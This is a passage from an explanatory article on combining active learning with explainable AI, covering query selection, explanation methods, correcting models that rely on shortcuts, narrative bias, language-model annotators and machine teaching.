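# How experts teach models and models teach people: active learning combined with explanation

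## Active learning, explanation, and learning in both directions

Active learning is a method of training a machine-learning model in which the model selects the examples for a person to label. Explainable AI techniques show people the reasons for a model's output. Researchers who combine the two hope that the model will learn from an expert's labels and that people will learn from the model's explanations. It is easy to check what the model learned by scoring it on examples held back from training. Finding out what people learned requires testing them, and those tests have often measured something else.

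### One turn of the loop

Factory inspection is a simple example of this arrangement. An inspector checks the logos printed on electric shavers for defects such as doubled or broken printing. A camera photographs each part, and a model estimates the probability of a defect. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that accepts the model's classification when its score is decisive and sends doubtful parts to the inspector with a hint about where the defect may be.

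Suppose the model gives one photograph a defect probability of 0.60. The photograph becomes a query, an example that the model sends to a person for a label or other feedback. The person who answers queries is the annotator, and an inspector with professional knowledge of the task is an expert annotator. The screen shows the photograph, the prediction and an anomaly map, an overlay that colours the region behind the score. Here it colours a grey fleck beside the last letter. The inspector recognises the fleck as dust and labels the part good. The system adds the photograph and its label to the training data and retrains the model. Retraining changes the probabilities for all the remaining photographs, and the system uses the new probabilities to choose the next query.

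Some tools collect more than a label. The inspection software in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) lets an inspector accept, reject or adjust the outlined region, and separately confirm the verdict on the whole image. Training that also uses people's corrections to the explanation is called explanatory interactive learning.

The model gains one more labelled example from this turn, but it is much less certain what the inspector learns. After seeing twenty flecks of dust, they may know that this model misclassifies dust as damage. They may have noticed a kind of broken print that they used to overlook. Or they may have glanced at the coloured patch, agreed with it and moved on. In that case the label is also suspect, because the model's suggestion may have swayed their judgement, an effect called anchoring.

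### How the model chooses its queries

Active learning exists because labels are usually harder to get than data. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives the example of speech recordings, where a trained linguist can take nearly seven hours to mark the individual sounds in one minute of audio. *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (Rožanec, Novalija and colleagues, 2022) lists the assumptions behind the method: the model can learn by asking questions, there are plenty of questions to ask, and people can answer only some of them.

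In the most common form of active learning, the model starts with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled examples. It ranks the pool, sends the top example to the annotator and trains again on the enlarged labelled set. Uncertainty sampling, the simplest ranking rule, picks the example for which the model's prediction is least certain. According to IEEE's reference page *Active learning*, it is the default strategy and the baseline for every new method.

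A usual measure of how unsure the model is about an example x is entropy, which adds up over the possible labels yᵢ:

H(x) = −Σᵢ P(yᵢ | x) log₂ P(yᵢ | x)

With two labels, entropy is zero when the model gives one of them a probability of 1, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when each has 0.5. Suppose three photographs have defect probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.20. The photograph at 0.60 has an entropy of 0.60 × 0.74 + 0.40 × 1.32, or about 0.97 bits, compared with about 0.72 bits for the one at 0.20 and 0.29 bits for the one at 0.95, so the inspector gets them in that order. Ranking the photographs by how close their probabilities are to 0.5 would give the same order. Entropy becomes useful when there are more than two labels, such as "good", "doubled print" and "broken print". On a running production line, where parts arrive one at a time, a threshold can replace the ranking, and the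 inspector gets every part whose uncertainty exceeds it.

Choosing examples by uncertainty can greatly reduce the number of labels a model needs. In a toy problem that Settles uses, with 400 points from two classes, a model reached an accuracy of 0.7 with 30 randomly chosen labels and 0.9 with 30 chosen by uncertainty. On a real task, telling baseball posts from hockey posts, the accuracies after 30 new labels were 0.73 and 0.81, respectively. However, choosing by uncertainty is known to favor outliers. An example can be on the border between two labels but resemble nothing else in the pool, so labeling it improves the model very little. One remedy is to multiply each example's uncertainty by its average similarity to the rest of the pool.

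All of this helps the model, but it has side effects for the annotator. An inspector who sees only queries sees an unrepresentative sample of the factory's output, with a high share of borderline cases. These are also the cases where the model's predictions are least reliable. If the probabilities are well calibrated, 60 of every 100 parts scored 0.60 are defective, so a verdict of "defective" on such a part is wrong 40 times in 100. The explanation shown with it is then explaining a verdict not much more reliable than a coin toss. A person who wanted to learn inspection from the model would have good reason to ask for different examples.

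### What an explanation contains

A local explanation describes why the model gave a particular output for one example, whereas a global explanation describes the model as a whole. In explainable active learning, each query comes with the model's prediction and a local explanation.

One is a list of feature weights. For a model that predicts flu, the list might show "sneeze" and "headache" counting towards the diagnosis and "no fatigue" counting against it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, compute such weights with a method called LIME. To explain the classification of a document, LIME makes many copies with random words removed, runs each copy through the model and records the output. It then fits a simple linear model to those results by minimising

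Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the original model's output on copy z, g(z) is the simple model's output, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy departs from the original document. A cap on the number of words keeps the list readable. The coefficients of the simple model are the feature weights, and they describe the original model only in the neighbourhood of that one document. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also produces feature weights, but uses results from game theory to settle how much of a prediction each feature accounts for.

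The other form is a highlighted image region. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) starts from the last convolutional layer of an image network, a stack of small grids that respond to visual patterns and still keep track of where in the picture those patterns lie. It calculates how strongly the score for a class, such as "dog", would react to a small change in each grid, and averages the result into one weight per grid. It then adds the weighted grids together and sets negative totals to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. This produces a coarse map, 14 by 14 cells in some of the networks tested, which the software stretches over the photograph. The calculation needs one pass forward through the network and part of a pass back. LIME can also highlight image regions, but in 2016 it took around ten minutes per picture on a large network, which is too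 slow for someone with many parts to inspect.

### Understanding the model and learning the task

Rožanec and colleagues (2023) argue that active learning and explanation complement each other. Active learning uses human expertise to teach machines, and explanation helps people learn how machines learn and reason. In *Towards Human-AI Mutual Learning*, Wang and Chen (2024) propose a more ambitious version, in which people and AI systems preserve, exchange and improve knowledge as they work together. They expect novices to gain knowledge from the model's output and experts to compare that output with what they already know. These are potential benefits, which their position paper does not measure.

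The 2023 claim is weaker than it may seem, because an inspector who learns how a model reasons may inspect no better than before. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Snow became a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. They showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Twelve students mentioned snow as a possible feature. After seeing explanations for the same ten pictures, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three. The explanations helped more students notice the shortcut, but they would not help anyone tell a wolf from a husky.

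*Why not both?* (2023) describes a more formal test of the same kind of knowledge. Participants answered nine multiple-choice questions about a model at the end of the session. Those who had seen explanations understood the model better than those who had seen only predictions, and were also better at working out what it would predict.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) expresses the distinction mathematically. It uses f for the true relation between examples and labels, and g for the relation the model has learned. An explanation derived from g alone can improve a person's understanding of g. But once the person has seen the model's prediction, the explanation adds nothing about f unless the person brings some knowledge of the task. The paper gives the example of an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. Highlighting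 "basketball" lets the alien learn that the model associates this string of symbols with the sports category, but the alien can't judge whether that association is right without knowing what basketball is, as a human reader does.

The proof covers one case at a time and assumes that the person's knowledge stays fixed, so it does not rule out learning over many cases. Chen and colleagues describe how such learning might happen. A model that detects fake hotel reviews puts weight on the word "Chicago", which puzzles most people at first. A reader might work out that someone inventing a stay in Chicago names the city but has no street or neighbourhood to mention. That would be new knowledge about fake reviews, which the reader could use without the model. A reader who remembered only that "Chicago" is suspicious would have learned a shortcut without understanding the reason for it.

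Active learning itself raises a further difficulty for the two-way claim. Chen and colleagues point out that using human labels as the truth means assuming the person already knows the task perfectly. Much active learning with experts uses labels this way. If the inspector's label is correct by definition, the inspector has nothing left to learn about defects, and explanations can only help them find the model's mistakes. The only people who could learn the task are then novices, or experts whose answers can be proved wrong by an outside check such as an electrical test or a biopsy. Selvaraju and colleagues likewise saw teaching people as the purpose of explanation only where AI is much stronger than humans, as in chess or Go, whereas uncertainty sampling brings people in where the model is weakest.

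### What would count as evidence that people learn

Better performance with a model's help is easily mistaken for learning. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards. Workers were randomly assigned to see either a model's quality score or the same score plus a heatmap of suspected defects. Average accuracy, counting good and defective boards equally, was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with the heatmap. This is strong evidence that the heatmap helps, but every worker had assistance for every photograph, so the result doesn't show whether anyone became a better inspector. When the researchers repeated the task with untrained people recruited online, the heatmap raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared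 with 7.7 for the factory workers, as one would expect if much of its value lay in showing people where to look. Accuracy with assistance is also the most common measure in the 32 experiments that Chen and colleagues reviewed.

An unaided test removes the model's predictions and explanations, so the score can't be due to the tool's help. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports such a test for a game scored in discs. Players did significantly better while they had AI assistance. But in later rounds without it, they held 0.25 more discs per game than players who had never had it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .55).

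A comparison group without explanations is needed to account for practice, since people who inspect 200 boards may improve through practice alone. This group should see the same examples and predictions, because comparing against a group with no AI would only show the combined effect of predictions and explanations. A fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret without a comparison group. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites a study by Rani and colleagues in which dialogues with an AI improved people's judgements at the time, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over four weeks. Either reliance on the AI or boredom could explain the fall.

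Delaying the test rules out gains that last only while the material is fresh. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) summarises a study in which physics undergraduates with a specially designed AI tutor beat their classmates on an immediate test, which doesn't show how much they retained. It also describes high-school students who did better at mathematics while practising with a general-purpose AI, but later did worse on an unaided examination than students who had practised without it. The length of the delay is a matter of judgement, and *Verification Learning Theory* sets a demanding standard of months after practice.

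People can't pass a test on new cases by remembering particular answers. New cases also reveal shortcuts if they come from a different source. A person who had learned to look for snow would pass a test made from the original wolf photographs. An inspector's test should use items from ordinary production rather than from the queries, and the correct answers should not come from the model.

In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) ask for measurements of both people and agents, including whether people's knowledge and skills last after the interaction. A study without all these measurements can still support a narrower claim. The table ranks kinds of evidence by how much they can show about human learning, most informative first.

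| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to explanations or none, then a delayed unaided test on new cases | Explanations caused a lasting gain in skill | Whether the gain carries over to other tasks and workplaces |
| The same design with an immediate test | Explanations caused a gain | Whether it lasts |
| Unaided skill before and after, with no comparison group; most workplace records | Skill changed | What changed it |
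| Accuracy with the model's help switched on, as in Senoner and colleagues | The help works while people have it | Whether anything remains afterwards |
| Questions about the model, as in Ribeiro and colleagues and *Why not both?* | People understand the model | Whether they do the task any better |
| People's own reports | They believe they learned or did well | Whether they did |
| Simulated annotators, mathematical models, design proposals | What could happen under stated assumptions | What happens with real people |

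The order in the middle is debatable. Workplace records cover years of work with real consequences, so a large, well-matched set of them may deserve more weight than a small laboratory experiment. Self-reports belong near the bottom. In the disc game, players who had used the AI rated their own success in the unaided rounds significantly higher than comparison players rated theirs, although they did not perform reliably better.

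Simulated annotators rank last as evidence about human learning, but they can show what an algorithm gains from answers of a known quality. The inspection software in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* could train newcomers by letting them compare their decisions with cases that experts have reviewed, but this use is a proposal that its developers did not evaluate. There is even less evidence about learning across a whole company. The review *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) found no paper that measured two-way learning between staff and AI as a capability of the firm.

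## Algorithms that learn from corrected explanations, tested on simulated experts

When an inspector labels a part "defective", the label doesn't record which mark on the part was the defect, so the model has to infer that from many labelled photographs. If an irrelevant feature appears in every defective example, more labels of the same kind won't reveal that it is irrelevant. Explanatory interactive learning lets the expert mark such features as irrelevant in the model's explanation.

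Suppose the factory photographs its rejected shavers at a bench with a bright lamp. Every defective part in the training collection then has a patch of glare, and no sound part does. A very simple model uses two features, broken print and glare, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent:

score = w₁ × (broken print) + w₂ × (glare) − 2

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a defect probability. On this collection, any two weights that add up to 4 give identical results: 0.88 for every defective part and 0.12 for every sound one. Training might produce a weight of 1 for broken print and 3 for glare, and checking the model's predictions against the inspector's labels would reveal no problem. On the production line, the model would give a defect probability of only 0.27 to a part with broken print and no glare, and 0.73 to a sound part with glare.

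### How CAIPI turns a correction into training data

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced an algorithm called CAIPI that can break this kind of tie. Each round starts as in explainable active learning: CAIPI picks a query and shows it to the expert with the model's prediction and a LIME explanation. (The name is short for caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes.)

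The expert can respond in three ways. If the prediction and the explanation are both correct, the expert has nothing to fix. If the prediction is wrong, the expert supplies the correct label, as in ordinary active learning. CAIPI assumes that the explanation is wrong too, but doesn't ask the expert to correct it. The new case is a correct prediction with a wrong explanation, which Teso and Kersting call "right for the wrong reasons". The expert then marks every feature that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant to the task.

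CAIPI turns these marks into new training examples. It copies the query, changes only the feature that the expert ruled out, and keeps the label. The changed feature can take a random value, a chosen alternative, or a value from another training example of the same class. If the expert marks m features and CAIPI makes c copies for each, one correction adds c × m examples.

In the shaver example, the inspector sees a part with broken print and glare, which the model has correctly called defective, and marks the glare as irrelevant. CAIPI adds a copy without glare, still labelled "defective". The current model gives this copy a defect probability of only 0.27, so retraining has an error to correct. A similar correction to a sound part adds a copy with glare, labelled "good". Once the training set contains all four combinations of print and glare, the model can fit them only by relying on the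 print. If its weights move to 4 for broken print and 0 for glare, the defect probabilities change as follows.

| Part | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Broken print, glare | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Broken print, no glare | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Sound print, glare | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Sound print, no glare | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The first and last rows, the only combinations in the original collection, don't change, so someone who checked the model only on photographs from the lamp bench would conclude that the correction had no effect.

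Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on 70,000 small pictures of clothing. They added a patch to a corner of each picture, whose shade indicated the correct label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, a neural network reached 48% accuracy in the test. One counterexample per training picture raised this to 82%, and three or five raised it to 85%. This is good evidence that the counterexamples work, but the experiment didn't test active learning, because every training picture came with a correction and the algorithm chose no queries.

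They did run the full loop on other tasks. In one task, two rules explained all the labels equally well, and corrections steered a suitable classifier towards whichever rule the researchers had picked. A second classifier, which tended to spread its weight over many features, barely responded to the same corrections. So an expert's advice is of limited use if the model can't easily represent it.

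### Penalising the model for using the wrong features

Making counterexamples requires a way to edit the data. Replacing a word is easy, but removing glare from a photograph without leaving traces is harder. An older method, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, developed for neural networks, leaves the examples alone and changes the training objective instead. The network learns by minimising this loss:

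L = −Σₙ Σₖ y(n,k) log p(n,k) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [A(n,d) · ∂/∂x(n,d) Σₖ log p(n,k)]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is small when the model gives the correct labels high probabilities. In this term, y(n,k) is 1 if k is the correct label of example n and 0 otherwise, and p(n,k) is the model's probability for that label.

The middle term contains the expert's correction. A(n,d) is 1 if the expert has marked feature d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the sum of the log probabilities over all labels would change if that feature changed slightly. Squaring it makes increases and decreases count alike. The term is therefore large when the model's output is sensitive to a marked feature, and unmarked features add nothing to it. The last term is a standard penalty that keeps the model's parameters θ small. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

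With two labels and the simple shaver model, the derivative for glare is w₂(1 − 2p), where p is the defect probability. For the part with broken print and glare, it is 3 × (1 − 1.76), or about −2.3, so the penalty before multiplying by λ₁ is about 5.2. The right-answers term for the same part is 0.13. Moving the glare weight to broken print leaves the right-answers term unchanged and cuts the penalty to zero, so the penalty favors the corrected model during training.

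The formula is awkward for active learning because, with two labels, its penalty is weakest on the borderline examples that uncertainty sampling selects. At a defect probability of 0.60, the same glare weight would produce a penalty of only 0.36, and at 0.50 it would produce none.

The usual way to choose λ₁ is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-back data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, models that use it score better. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. On handwritten digits with a misleading grey patch in one corner, their network scored 99.6% in training but 55% in the test. When the patches were marked as irrelevant, it scored about 96% in the test, as did an identical network trained on ordinary digits.

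Corrections can also reduce the number of labelled examples a model needs. In a toy task with coloured squares, the network needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy from labels alone, but fewer than 100 when the penalty discouraged it from using any square except the four that mattered. This hint is unusually generous because it gives away most of the answer, but specialists often know where on an image the evidence should be.

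For experts who can't say in advance which features are wrong, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models. Training penalizes each new model for using the features that earlier models relied on most, and the expert picks the model whose reasons make sense. On the digits with grey patches, the first model trained with this penalty avoided the shortcut without any marks from an expert.

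### Sugar beets, skin lesions and the results since

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020), a study of plant disease, is the best-known scientific application. The team took 2,410 images of discs cut from sugar beet leaves and laid on agar, a nutrient jelly. About a fifth were from healthy plants and the rest from plants infected with a leaf-spot fungus. A network trained on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than a colour photograph, separated healthy from infected samples with 99% accuracy, weighting the two classes equally. Grad-CAM maps showed that it recognised infected samples largely by the agar, which reflected light differently under diseased leaves.

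A plant biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. Schramowski and colleagues therefore marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant in every image and retrained the network with a version of the "right for the right reasons" loss. Accuracy on the original kind of image fell to 95%, as expected when a network loses a useful shortcut. The team had no test images without the shortcut, so they made some by painting over the background. When they painted it with the average colour of the whole image, retraining raised accuracy from 50%, no better than guessing, to 82%. With the average colour of the background alone, accuracy rose from 81% to 87%.

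The correction clearly helped, but how much depends heavily on how one fills in the background. It did not fully work on ordinary colour images. The network trained on them kept using the background at every penalty strength the team tried, probably because colour images contain less information about the disease.

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) compared six correction methods on the same data. On digits with a misleading corner patch, all six raised test accuracy from 78.9% to at least 96.6%. On clothing pictures with the same kind of patch, the uncorrected network scored 58.3%. The "right for the right reasons" loss raised this to 89.4%, but a method that rewards attention to the correct region, without penalising attention to the wrong one, scored 58.2%.

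On real images of skin lesions, none of the six methods improved accuracy, although some greatly changed the explanations. With a Grad-CAM version of the penalty, the share of the explanation on the irrelevant region dropped from 35.2% to 0.9%, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. The researchers suspected that the images contained other shortcuts that nobody had marked. They considered the cleaner explanations a success in themselves, which is hard to accept if the purpose was better diagnosis.

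The comparison also varied the quality of the feedback. Most methods did about as well when the marks covered only part of the misleading patch. Counterexamples gained only 6.7 points on the digits instead of 20, because the edited copies still contained some of the patch. One penalty method gained nearly as much from arbitrary marks (17.8 points) as from correct ones (18.2 points), so its improvement can't have come from the expert's knowledge. Testing only correct feedback would not have revealed this.

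*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) points out that common explanation methods can give opposite importance scores to two inputs that people can't tell apart. Correcting a model's explanations with penalties based on these scores gives training an unreliable signal.

The newest comparison, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026), measured the model's behaviour separately from its explanations. The team pasted clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch, a background that tended to match the label, or a tint over the whole picture. Training on copies of the images that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average when the shortcut stopped working. Methods that act on the explanation itself raised it by at most 1.6 points, even though they moved up to 14 percentage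 points more of the explanation onto the clothing.

These gains are much smaller than the earlier ones. The shortcuts were often weaker, leaving less to correct, and the networks were different. But the ranking of the methods matters for anyone designing a system for experts. An expert who sees the highlighted region move from the glare to the print would conclude that the model has learned the correction, but may be wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues describe one setting in which the model came to rely more on the clothing, but its explanations shifted even more than its actual reliance did and became a less accurate guide to its behaviour. Training on explanations can therefore make them less informative to people.

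None of the methods dealt well with the tint, because no outline separates it from the clothing. Glare across a whole photograph would pose a similar problem. One alternative is to give feedback on concepts instead of pixels. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes image classifiers that base their predictions on typical parts, such as a bird's wing, and let a person remove the parts the model should not use.

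### Confident mistakes that never become queries

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) stresses that people can correct a shortcut only after they notice it. In explainable active learning, the expert sees explanations only for the uncertain cases chosen as queries, so they may never see a mistake that the model makes with high confidence.

In *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) scattered 941 blue points over a square and placed 100 red points in 25 small clusters on a five-by-five grid. They started a classifier with a handful of labelled points that covered only a few of the red clusters, and it confidently labelled everything else blue. It was uncertain only around the clusters it had already found, so uncertainty sampling kept selecting points there, and the model did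 well on them. An expert who followed the queries and explanations would have seen a competent classifier and had no hint of the missing clusters. The researchers call this narrative bias.

A fuller paper, *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020), measured the bias as the difference between a model's F1 score on the queries and on separate test data. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses true cases or raises false alarms. On the red and blue points, uncertainty sampling overstated the model's F1 by 0.34. A rule that favoured typical as well as uncertain points still overstated it by 0.30.

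Their remedy is to let the person choose the examples, guided by a global explanation. After each round of training, the software summarises the whole classifier as a list of rules, usually between 5 and 30. One rule from a hepatitis dataset predicts death for patients aged between 38.5 and 48.5 whose alkaline phosphate reading is above 73. A doctor who knows this is wrong can supply a counterexample, which the software adds to the training set before retraining the classifier and rewriting the rules.

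With this method, a simulated supervisor trained the classifier of red and blue points to an average F1 of 0.70. The alternatives, including one in which the supervisor chose examples without seeing any rules, reached between 0.47 and 0.55. On real data, the method did better than the alternatives on a wine dataset (0.95 against 0.91 at best) and worse on a speech-sound dataset (0.63 against 0.71). Even after the researchers planted hidden clusters in the real datasets, the differences were modest and only some favored the method. The evidence for a large advantage comes mainly from one artificial dataset that the researchers designed to show the problem.

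The reported reduction in narrative bias also needs careful reading, because the simulated supervisor chooses an example the model gets wrong whenever it can find one. The model's score on those examples is therefore close to zero almost by definition. They can't make the model look better than it is, but a person who saw only failures might underrate it.

Rules also only summarize a classifier, so the two can disagree. Popordanoska and colleagues prove that an ideal teacher working from such summaries can train a classifier whose error is at most 2ρ, where ρ is the largest disagreement between any classifier under consideration and its summary. If ρ is 10%, this limit is 20%. More detailed rules would reduce the disagreement but give the expert more to read. The researchers suggest using ordinary queries most of the time and showing the rules occasionally, for instance when new labels have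 stopped changing the model.

### Looking for bad explanations as a way to choose queries

Many developers already read explanations for a sample of predictions, notice something odd and collect similar examples to be labelled, without calling this active learning. Nguyen and Ghose (2023), in *Are Good Explainers Secretly Human-in-the-Loop Active Learners?*, argue that it is active learning in which a person helps choose the examples. If they are right, people who promote explanations as a tool for improving models should show that this practice beats uncertainty sampling, which doesn't need explanations or a person to read them.

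To make the comparison, they replaced the developer with an automatic procedure. It takes a random sample of predictions and looks for pairs with similar explanations but different predicted labels, which suggests that the model can't tell two kinds of example apart. Each example's score is the sum of its explanation similarities to the examples it is paired with. In their illustration, one example has similarities of 0.7 and 0.8 to two examples with the opposite predicted label, so it scores 1.5, while the other two score 0.7 and 0.8. The procedure then searches the pool for unlabelled examples that resemble those with high scores.

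The test used a standard collection of sentences labelled for sentiment, starting with 100 labels and adding 200 at a time. This rule produced a more accurate classifier than random choice or two uncertainty-based rules. However, the result covers only one dataset and four runs, and the uncertainty-based rules were weak baselines because they did no better than random choice. It is also unknown whether the formula behaves like a developer. A person might notice sarcasm in a review and search for more of it, but similarity scores could easily miss it. Nguyen and Ghose name a study with real users as the next step.

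Their procedure does have one advantage over explaining only the uncertain cases, because the developer reads a random sample that may include high-confidence mistakes.

### When language models supply the labels

All these methods assume that labels are expensive, which is no longer true for many text tasks. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared labels from crowdworkers and GPT-5.2 for detecting hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. The crowdworkers' labels cost $316 for 3,800 comments, while GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 comments for $28. A small classifier trained on GPT-5.2's labels outperformed classifiers trained on the human ones when GPT-5.2 was given the same two questions as the crowdworkers: whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays the group negatively. Giving GPT-5.2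 a single overall question did not produce the same advantage.

Hakimi and colleagues tried four active learning selection rules with up to 530 labels, and none reliably beat random choice, whether the labels came from people or from a language model. They had already used another language model to remove comments that weren't about immigration, which may have left less room for a selection rule to help. They also cite a survey that found active learning still in wide use, with 94% of practitioners calling annotation a limiting factor. Saving a few hundred labels isn't valuable when 26,000 cost less than a restaurant meal for two, but it still is where each label takes a specialist's time.

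Some researchers have replaced human annotators entirely with language models. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) combines the answers of several models to label the queries, and reports performance comparable to that of human annotators. However, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) tested leading models on five datasets from three professional domains and found that they fell short of human experts, even with extra reasoning. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so this gap may have narrowed or closed. The TikTok study can't settle whether it has, because its annotators were crowdworkers rather than experts.

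Experts still have work to do in these systems, but less of it is labelling examples one by one. The TikTok study judged every classifier against people's answers on 1,200 comments. A specialist independently checked 120 of these and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3%. *DALL* (2026), which presents a labelling system, describes people increasingly checking and correcting labels proposed by a language model, and warns that they may accept the proposals too readily. This matters particularly for the test set, because hastily approved machine labels can't be used to detect the machine's errors.

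*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) proposes sending experts the cases on which several language models give different answers. The models then use the experts' feedback to revise the codebook, the written guide that defines each label, so one expert answer can affect thousands of later labels. A small amount of this feedback produced a better codebook than one that experts had written by hand, whereas asking experts to edit the codebook directly seemed a poorer use of their time. But choosing cases by disagreement has the same weakness as uncertainty sampling. If all the models make the same mistake, they agree, and the expert never sees the case.

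### What simulated experts leave out

Almost every result on corrected explanations in this section comes from a simulated expert. Teso and Kersting used a program that always returned correct labels and complete corrections. In the task of sorting messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, a statistical procedure even chose which words the program treated as relevant. In the sugar beet study, a real biologist made one judgement, and software applied it to 2,410 images.

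Simulated experts are useful because they give every algorithm the same feedback, and hundreds of runs cost almost nothing. Some simulations also include errors. Popordanoska and colleagues varied how reliably their simulated supervisor picked the worst rule, and found that performance held up well even when it often picked a different one. But those errors were random, and a person's mistakes often have a pattern. An inspector who believes that glare is a sign of damaged plastic will approve the wrong explanation every time, so averaging over more of the inspector's answers won't help.

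Simulations also leave out how people respond to what they see on the screen. Hakimi and colleagues used human labels in their active-learning runs, but people had supplied them beforehand without seeing the classifier's predictions, so the labels can't show anchoring. Order may matter too, since a run of good explanations at the start could make people less critical of later ones. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) examines such order effects within and between sessions. Teso and Kersting expected that early explanations, from a model that has learned very little, might confuse people, and advised hiding them for the first few rounds. They couldn't test this advice with their simulated annotator because explanations can't confuse it.

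Experiments with simulated experts also leave out the time each correction takes. Outlining a patch of glare takes longer than pressing "defective", and reading 30 rules takes longer still. Counting each of these as one query favours the methods that take up the most expert time per query. A fair comparison would count minutes, which requires timing real people.

Finally, a simulated expert cannot learn anything new. Only about half of the infected sugar beet samples had visible spots, and the corrected network could still classify samples that looked healthy. A plant biologist who studied the network's maps of those leaves might have discovered an early sign of the disease, but the simulated expert could only compare the maps with an outline of each leaf.

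## Mathematical models of a machine that teaches a person

Active learning assumes that the person knows the right answer and the model has to learn it. Machine teaching swaps these roles. An algorithm that already has the correct rule chooses examples, and sometimes explanations, from which a person can learn it. Stating the rule would be quicker, but many rules are hard to put into words. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who can classify rocks but can't transfer that ability directly to students, and so picks informative specimens for them to study.

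### Finding a threshold with random examples, queries or a teacher

The standard example is a threshold on a line. Suppose the only defect on a shaver is faded printing, measured from 0 (crisp) to 1 (invisible), and the factory rejects every shaver with fading above a threshold of 0.6. The learner knows that a threshold exists but not its value, and has to narrow it down to an interval 0.01 wide.

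A learner can study randomly chosen parts with their correct labels. The threshold must lie between the most faded good part and the least faded defective one. If fading is spread evenly from 0 to 1, n parts divide the line into n + 1 gaps with an average length of 1/(n + 1), so 99 parts bring the average down to 0.01. This is only a rough estimate of the gap around the threshold, because a wide gap is more likely to contain the threshold than a narrow one. With 100 parts, that gap averages about 0.02, and a learner who guesses its middle is within 0.01 of the threshold about 86% of the time.

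An active learner starts by asking about a part at 0.5, and the answer "good" rules out every threshold below 0.5. It next asks about a part at 0.75, and each further answer halves the remaining interval. After n queries the interval is 1/2ⁿ wide, so it takes seven queries to get the width below 0.01 (1/128, or about 0.008).

A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, a good part at 0.596 and a defective part at 0.604. Any threshold that agrees with both lies in an interval 0.008 wide. For ten times the precision, a learner would need about 1,000 random examples or 10 queries, but the teacher would still need only two examples. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) calls the advantage of queries over random examples an exponential speedup, because the number of random examples needed grows with 1/ε and the number of queries with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error.

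The same arithmetic applies when an expert teaches a model. An inspector who already knows the threshold could supply two well-chosen parts instead of answering seven queries. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the software could explain to the inspector what makes a pair good, which it can do without knowing the threshold.

All three figures depend on strong assumptions. The learner must know that the rule is a single threshold, perceive fading exactly, receive only correct labels, remember every example and permanently discard any threshold that conflicts with one of them. The teacher also has to know how the learner learns. In general, the teacher looks for the set of examples D that minimises

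TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η · TeachingCost(D), where θ̂ = Learner(D)

Here θ̂ is the rule the learner derives from the examples, the risk measures how far that rule falls short, and η is the weight on the cost of the lesson.

Zhu and colleagues show how sensitive the result is to the learner, using a student who estimates the slope of a line from a single example. The student shrinks every estimate towards zero by computing xy/(x² + λ), where a larger λ means more shrinkage. A teacher who wants the student to learn a slope of 1, and believes that λ is 1, can compensate by exaggerating and showing x = 1 with y = 2. The student then computes 2/(1 + 1) = 1, as intended. But if λ is really 2, the student computes 2/(1 + 2), or about 0.67, instead of 1. The example is also false, since the true line has y = 1 at x = 1, and Zhu and colleagues note that lying to students may raise ethical questions.

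### A learner who changes hypothesis at random
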